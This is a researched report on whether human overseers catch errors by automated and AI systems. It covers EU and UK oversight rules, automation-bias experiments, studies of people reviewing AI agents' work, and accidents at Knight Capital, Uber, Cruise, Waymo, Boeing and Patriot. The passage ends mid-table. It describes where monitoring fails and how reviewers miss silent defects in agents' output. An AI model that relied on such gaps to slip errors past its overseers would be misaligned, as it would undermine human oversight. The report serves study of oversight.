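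### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost control of a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers in the days before but missed the eighth. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it.

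The old function no longer registered when an order was complete, so it kept trading. Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $170,000 per second.

Knight's staff could have noticed the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the program and described an error. But Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30.

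After the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed a large and growing position in one of the firm's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the position had come from.

They then tried to repair the program while it was still sending orders. They acted quickly, before they had found the cause, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and made the losses worse.

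Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access. According to the order, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event. An automatic limit would probably have kept the loss small even with the faulty server running. The CFTC also discusses a "kill switch" that cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones until authorised staff allow trading again. Knight's staff could have used one without knowing which server was at fault, but they would have needed clear guidance on when to disconnect the system, which the SEC found Knight had not given them.

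## What must human overseers do by law, and do they catch errors?

Knight Capital's staff had to improvise when their software went wrong, but legislators are trying to settle in advance what overseers must know and be able to do. The European Union's AI Act has an article on human oversight, and a British parliamentary committee has argued that a person's presence alone is not enough. Both rest on the assumption that people with the right information and powers will catch a machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption many times, with mostly discouraging results.

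### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applicants or rates borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the text as it stood in July 2026. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build the safeguards in, or specify safeguards for the organisation that uses the system. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to do five things, shown here with made-up examples:

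| Overseers must be able to | Example: software that ranks job applicants |
| --- | --- |
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the software ranks career changers unreliably |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a ranking without reading the applications |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of doing well in the job |
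| Override, reverse or ignore the output, or not use the system | The recruiter can invite an applicant whom the software ranked last |
| Interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state | The recruiter can suspend the software, and applications then wait for a person |

The article requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. On automation bias, it requires suppliers only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a recruiter can be aware of it and still give in to it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes this clause as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight and examines its legal implications.

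A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a wrong match can do the most harm.

None of these duties applies yet. The original Act would have introduced them in August 2026 for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate from 2 August 2028.

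### The British committee's objection

Britain has no general AI law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for one, along with a new regulator. The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick, *Human rights in the loop*, 2026). It argues that someone who reviews an automated decision should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output.

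Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission to disagree and enough time to act on it. A recruiter might spot an unfair rejection and still let it stand because the manager expects 200 decisions a day.

The committee's report makes recommendations and does not change the law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments. However, British data protection rules already distinguish between real and nominal human involvement. The ICO, the data protection regulator, says that an employer cannot rely on its managers' role in configuring a hiring model, and that human involvement must extend to every candidate, including those with low scores. Otherwise, a recruiter could read only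 the top 20 applications and never discover that the software had wrongly ranked someone 150th.

### The ironies of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, about operators whose employers had automated most of their work. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they cannot automate, which are often the hardest. Operators spend the rest of their time watching a process that runs well, and people cannot concentrate for much more than half an hour on a screen where almost nothing happens. Their skills also fade without practice, yet they have to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which takes more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator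 training.

Bainbridge also argued that if a company uses a computer because it decides better than people or takes more into account, nobody can fully check its decisions in real time. The person overseeing it can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that some doctors are now in this position because they oversee diagnostic software meant to outperform them.

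Even a conscientious person has little reason to check a reliable machine closely. Suppose a delivery robot asks a nurse to approve 20 drug releases a shift, one request in a thousand is wrong, and a proper check takes 30 seconds. On average, the nurse needs more than eight hours of checking over 50 shifts to find one error. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational to turn to other work in such a situation. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people can develop what psychologists call learned carelessness.

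Rare errors are also harder to spot. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it. Green cites research in which London police judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

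People can also make the opposite mistake and reject an algorithm's good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Green reports that judges in several US jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore introduce new errors as well as correct the algorithm's.

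### Do people and AI decide better together?

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

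Whether people and AI were more accurate together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The AI's help improved people's accuracy, but the AI was still more accurate alone. In another experiment, on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

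These experiments used AI systems from 2023 or earlier. Today's systems are much stronger, so more tasks probably now resemble the hotel reviews than the birds. Human checks can still be useful, because average accuracy treats all errors alike. An overseer who wrongly rejects a few harmless decisions but prevents one fatal dose may be worth having even if overall accuracy falls.

### An experiment with recruiters and lenders

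In one of the largest direct tests of oversight, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Article 14 will cover both fields. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the test in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the applicants. For the hiring task, the applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending task, they received a loan, which tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back. The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They knew each applicant's age, gender, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

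About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people more cautious, since they followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals tended to choose women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared. With the generic AI, it became a preference for men, and Italians remained at a disadvantage.

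The professionals did not follow the advice blindly, though. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whichever one they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But the generic AI still changed which group lost out, so people can reject much of an AI's advice and yet be influenced by its bias.

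They also write that professionals overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences. Their regression results suggest something milder, because personal preferences had about as much influence with either AI as without one. In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said they saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were not willing to challenge company guidelines. The participants also wanted clearer rules on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

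The experiment greatly simplifies hiring. Recruiters do not normally select people for how fast they do arithmetic, and a discrimination lawsuit would cost a real employer more than the few euros at stake in the experiment. The comparison between the fair and the generic AI is still informative because the professionals faced the same task with both.

### Overseeing AI agents

Newer studies look at software agents, which carry out long tasks and leave a person to review the result. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, and many missed "silent" defects, which cause no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. How often they caught these defects varied a lot from task to task, but their confidence stayed about the same. An organisation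 therefore cannot judge whether a review worked by the reviewer's confidence or the number of checks in a log.

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who made and who caught each error in three experiments run mostly by AI agents. The human detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The agents often caught errors first, so the human would not necessarily have missed the rest. Agents usually found faults in code and logs, whereas the human noticed, for instance, that the measurements had drifted towards one type of crystal structure. That observation led the agents to a bias in how they were collecting data. The count excludes errors that nobody found, so the true detection rates are probably lower.

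Training or selection may make some people harder to mislead. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US military academy at West Point with members of the public. Participants made an identification before seeing advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 9.0% of cases, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. The gap is too large to be chance, but it could come from the cadets' training, their age or the kind of person who applies to West Point. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. It therefore cannot show whether cadets would notice a danger when the machine gives no warning, which is the usual situation for someone who watches an autonomous system.

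### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues offer a way to work out why a particular overseer fails. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this effectively only if four conditions hold. A nurse who approves the delivery robot's drug releases could fail any of them:

| Condition | What it requires | How the nurse could fail it |
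| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | The person can change the outcome | The drawer opens before the refusal reaches the robot |
| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it | The screen does not display the patient's allergies |
| Self-control | The person can choose an action and carry it out | The nurse is at the end of a double shift and cannot concentrate |
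| Fitting intentions | The person wants to reduce the risk | The nurse wants to clear the queue of requests |

They regard the first three conditions together as sufficient for moral responsibility, so someone who lacks one of them is not responsible for the result. This is close to the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which also requires understanding. Overseers seem to see their own responsibility in a similar way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. A company that gives its overseers no meaningful choice may therefore have overseers who do not feel responsible for the result and, on this view, are not responsible for it.

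Article 14 mostly covers causal power and epistemic access, by requiring that overseers be able to override, stop and understand the system. Its clause on automation bias touches on self-control. None of the five abilities concerns fitting intentions, though the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a manager who has to find the best candidates and also prevent discrimination. Making somebody else responsible for preventing discrimination would remove the conflict.

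Oversight also depends on overseers' working conditions. Sterz and colleagues warn that oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles will not work if the task is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore treats oversight as a job to be designed, with a stimulating task, some autonomy and a chance to master the work. The design should also cover pay and staffing, although technical specifications rarely include them.

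The four conditions are harder to apply before a failure than after one. The reviewers in *Looks Fine to Me* lacked sufficient epistemic access, but this became clear only when the researchers counted the defects the reviewers had missed. Until then, most people would have said that being able to see, run and change the code was enough. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave terms such as "sufficient" knowledge vague, because overseeing a factory robot requires a different level of knowledge from overseeing a university admissions tool. A hospital therefore still has to test its nurses to find out whether they know enough.

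### Which safeguards help?

Sterz and colleagues report that people can get better at spotting a system's errors if their training exposes them to some. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process plant, Elin Bahner and colleagues found that people who had experienced failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its later advice more carefully, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis. Telling people that a machine can fail is easier, but the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no visible effect.

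**Planted errors.** An organisation can also plant errors in everyday work. Airports, for example, project images of weapons into X-rays of harmless bags. Wolfe's results suggest that this helps, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. Planted errors also measure how well oversight works. If nurses catch 35 of 50 planted wrong drug requests, their true catch rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The software must keep the drawer shut when a nurse approves a planted request. Planted errors must also resemble real ones, or staff will learn to recognise the tests and keep missing real errors.

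Seeing a machine's answer can draw a person's attention to whatever supports it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score and then notices mainly the facts that fit. If the judge forms a view before seeing the score, the score cannot influence that first view. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested related methods on 199 people, such as making them wait for the AI's suggestion or decide before seeing it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but people liked them least. They also take time, so they suit a loan application much better than a car about to leave its lane.

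Many policies recommend explanations, but explanations have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between experiments with and without them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors when they saw the usual long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. The saved time is useful, but the extra confidence could be harmful if it leads people to stop checking earlier.

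Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the machine proposes a set of answers instead of one. The set contains the right answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, this led to more accurate decisions than letting people choose freely. But like any method that refers only doubtful cases to a person, it misses mistakes made with high confidence, so it is a bad choice where one mistake could kill someone.

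Two reviewers who each catch 70% of errors would together catch 91% if they worked independently. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because both may find the same wrong output convincing, and the second may relax on seeing that a colleague has approved it. Article 14's requirement that two people check a biometric match "separately" deals with at least this last problem.

**Accountability.** People may check more carefully if they have to justify their decisions. But Sterz and colleagues warn that someone who has to write a report after each override may stop overriding the system. A hospital could avoid this by asking nurses to explain a random sample of their decisions, including both approvals and refusals.

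Of these measures, having overseers decide before they see the system's output perhaps has the best experimental support, and training them with real failures also looks worthwhile. Neither comes close to making a person reliable as the final check on errors.

### Can a human check make a bad system look safe?

Green surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on governments' use of algorithms, and thinks rules on human oversight can do harm as well as too little good. Twenty of these documents restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, so an agency can escape the restriction by having an official approve each result. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

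Green warns that such rules make people accept systems they would otherwise reject. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing partly because judges remain free to depart from them, though the Wisconsin court acknowledged that the software was imperfect. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, similarly defended software that screens reports of child neglect, saying it would have few unintended effects because staff use their own judgement. If human judgement does not catch errors, the argument for using the software fails. The official who approved a bad decision may then take the blame instead of the company that sold the software or the agency that bought it.

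Allegheny County is also evidence against Green's general conclusion, as Green acknowledges. An evaluation found that staff there overrode many of the software's errors. Sterz and colleagues cite other operators who caught mistakes. Most of Green's evidence also concerns predictions about people that nobody can verify at the time, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A nurse who checks a drug against an allergy record has an easier task. The evidence is therefore a better argument for testing each arrangement than for concluding that oversight never works.

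Green's proposal is close to this. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all. If the algorithm violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human check would not make it acceptable. The agency would also have to present evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. It could start using the algorithm only after the public had reviewed the case and a democratic body had approved it. Crick likewise argues that organisations need evidence for their claims of meaningful oversight.

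Requiring proof may lead an agency that cannot afford a trial to keep its old procedure, and officials without software also make biased and inconsistent decisions. Trial results can also become outdated, because a software update may replace obvious errors with subtle ones. Regulators could reduce the burden by requiring a full trial only where mistakes are serious, and a short test with a few planted errors after each major update.

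The trial would also have to take place in real workplaces. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, its developers and the people it affects. A recruiter who is unsure about a ranking may ask a colleague, and a rejected applicant may point out a mistake that no recruiter noticed. Software that sounds certain could discourage such conversations, and an experiment with one person at one screen would not detect this. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends that organisations keep monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions and give staff data on their own performance and possible biases.

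A hospital could test the delivery robot's approval step by running the same set of drug requests, some of them deliberately wrong, past the software's allergy check alone, the nurse alone, and both together. If the nurse catches errors that the software misses, the hospital has a reason to keep the step and a measure of how much protection it gives. Otherwise, the hospital should remove the step or change what the nurse sees.

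## What do failures in cars, aircraft and air defence show?

A hospital can test whether its nurses catch wrong drug requests by planting some. Accident investigators usually learn whether people catch errors only after someone has been hurt, but they can often reconstruct what the machine and the person each did, sometimes to a fraction of a second.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reported on the crash in 2019.

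The car was a Volvo that Uber had modified to do all the driving on routes the company had mapped. Uber expected the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road, keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and take over in an emergency. The operator looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and up again about 1 second before it.

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
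| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle that was standing still |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, and began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gently |
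| 0.02 | Gave up control because the operator turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian because its designers had not allowed for people who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber's operators said they routinely encountered such people. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not detect that she was walking into the car's lane.

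Uber had added the one-second wait because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the wait, the software checked the hazard and left the operator to deal with it, but gave no alert. After the wait, it would brake hard only if that could avoid the collision completely, not just to make a crash less severe.

When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 43 mph. A rough calculation suggests that immediate braking at the software's maximum of 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph, but only to about 35 mph once the software's limit on how quickly braking could build up is included. The failure to predict her path in the preceding four seconds was therefore probably a more serious fault than the wait.

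The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off to prevent radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking on, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The operator had a clear view of Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, about twice the average takeover time in driving studies. But a television show was streaming on the operator's phone, and the operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it.

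Uber had made such lapses more likely and harder to catch. In autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of this operator. Their few checks of other operators had caught 18 breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had put a second operator back in each car and begun to monitor operators' attention during drives. It had also removed the one-second wait, left Volvo's braking switched on and set the software to retain an object's path history when its classification changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

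### The Cruise robotaxi that pulled over

A pedestrian's most serious injuries can come after the car has stopped. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from two reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors.

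Cruise had designed the car to move out of traffic after many kinds of collision to reach a fallback state. The industry calls this state a minimal risk condition, though it does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. Remote staff in Arizona could help, but nobody supervised the car continuously.

| Seconds from impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | A human-driven car hit the woman in the next lane |
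| −0.78 | She entered the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sent its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph and registered a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It began to pull over with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connected while the car was moving |
| 8.8 | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

If the car had braked as soon as the woman entered its lane, it would not have touched her. It had also recorded the first collision, a few feet away, but its software had not accounted for the possibility of that collision or of her ending up in front of the car.

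The decision to pull over was worse because the car was stationary and had no urgent reason to move. The software had misclassified the impact and did not recognise that someone was trapped, although a side camera filmed her legs. The car stopped early only because a wheel was slipping, and it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

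Remote staff could not have prevented the car from pulling over, because it set off one twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their approval to move again. The remote staff apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself the next morning.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. The recall covered the part of the software that detects a collision and chooses the response, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, one reason the state gave was that the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the day after the accident. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff,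 according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

A Waymo robotaxi responded differently when it hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026. The NTSB reports that the car stopped in its lane, and that a remote agent called emergency services and later directed it to the kerb. The child had stood up and walked away, so this was an easier case.

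### Waymo's remote staff

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest of these services in the United States. It had cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says that its software does all the driving. When the software encounters an ambiguous situation, it can send a question to a remote agent, who might describe the scene or suggest a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control while it waits and can reject the answer. Agents do not watch cars for trouble, and Waymo does not expect them to prevent collisions.

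Waymo's remote agents take a few seconds on average to answer, mostly because they have to look at the scene. The signal usually takes 0.15 seconds each way from US centres and 0.25 seconds from the Philippines, where about half the agents work. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

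Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each request occupied an agent for 30 seconds, they could handle at most 8,400 requests an hour, just under three per car. Nobody outside the company can say how close the agents are to that limit. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found that all seven companies it asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

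On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a Waymo agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent mistakenly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

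The senator cites this incident to question the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. The criticism is fair, because the car requested help when its software was uncertain and so may have had little basis for rejecting a confident answer. The senator also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence, but the agent worked in Michigan, and Waymo's policy of accepting foreign licences applies to its overseas staff. It seems more likely that the agent had a poor view of the bus or answered in a hurry.

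The software could also make this mistake without an agent's help. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its signals were still on. Waymo finished updating the software by mid-November 2025. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

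Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas over 127 million miles, so these failures do not show that its cars are more dangerous overall. But cars with a good safety record can still pose a particular danger to children. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and its remote assistant should be judged by whether they are acceptably safe together. A simple improvement would be to keep a car stopped for a possible school bus until its cameras show that the signals are off and the remote assistant confirms it.

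Waymo also says in its letter that its cars are designed to pull over after a collision whether or not an agent has confirmed it. As the Cruise accident showed, this is safe only if the car can reliably detect a person underneath it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the controls felt to pilots at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

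Boeing expected pilots to treat a faulty MCAS activation like any other unwanted movement of the tail, by countering it with switches on the control column and then cutting power to the tail's motor. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic.

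On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew in Indonesia flew a 737 MAX with a sensor that read 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the crew cut power to the motor, and they landed safely. But their maintenance report did not mention the cut-off switches or the stall warning that had shaken the control column throughout the flight. The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times and then handed over to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. The aircraft crashed about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

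After the crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator reminded pilots of the procedure for cutting electrical power. Ethiopian Airlines pilots used it on 10 March 2019. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the first officer called for the cut-off switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted. By then the engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying too fast for the crew to turn the tail back by hand. Almost three minutes later they apparently restored electrical power, MCAS acted again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

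Boeing's safety assessment had considered an unwanted tail movement only in isolation. In both accidents, the same bad sensor also set off the stall warning and made the speed and altitude readings disagree. The pilots had to find the cause among several alarms while pulling hard on the controls. American and French investigators later objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's actions, including the high engine power. Better flying might well have saved the aircraft, but Boeing's safety case for the software relied on pilots responding correctly and quickly, and the first crew had never heard of the software.

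Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Before US flights resumed, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay off if their readings differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It now acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the column. They also have to train for it in a simulator.

The original MCAS could not detect that its sensor was wrong, whereas the F-16's ground collision system stays off when its inputs have failed. MCAS also kept acting after the pilots had resisted it.

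### The Patriot shootings

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its software classifies each object the radar detects by its height, speed, course and response to an electronic identification signal. In one mode the crew must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

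In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when the Patriot system's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed without the crew noticing. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

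The British board of inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily check the track with other units. The crew was free to hold fire but had very little information with which to challenge the system's classification of the Tornado as a missile. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

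On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had generated a false track of a ballistic missile. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that after the first shooting, crews had to keep their launchers on standby as a precaution. When the false track appeared, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, apparently meaning only to prepare for a launch, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired.

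An ethical governor like Arkin's would not have helped in either case, because it also relies on correct labels. In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that crews were trained to trust the software. Training crews this way is close to teaching automation bias. Heavy automation and trust in the software might suit defence against a barrage of missiles, but in this war many friendly aircraft were flying. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, better identification equipment and a clearer picture of what other units could see.

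### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Under the directive, these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", and the US government has explained that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

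The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. A commander could exercise judgement by choosing where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. The directive also does not ban any class of autonomous weapon. It requires realistic testing, and the weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need.

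Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Patriot in automatic mode appears to be one of these. The directive's other requirements would still apply, and its rules on realistic testing and training address some of what went wrong in 2003. But if "appropriate" is read loosely, it could cover the judgment of a crew with a minute to decide and a wrong label on its screen. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress because it is internal policy.

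A United Nations group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its members gave it until 2026 to settle elements of a possible agreement and scheduled a review conference for November of that year. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Even a treaty agreed by then would bind only countries that ratified it, and the word "appropriate" would be just as hard to define.

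### Was the rule wrong, or could the person not act?

| Case | What was wrong with the machine's rule | What the person could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
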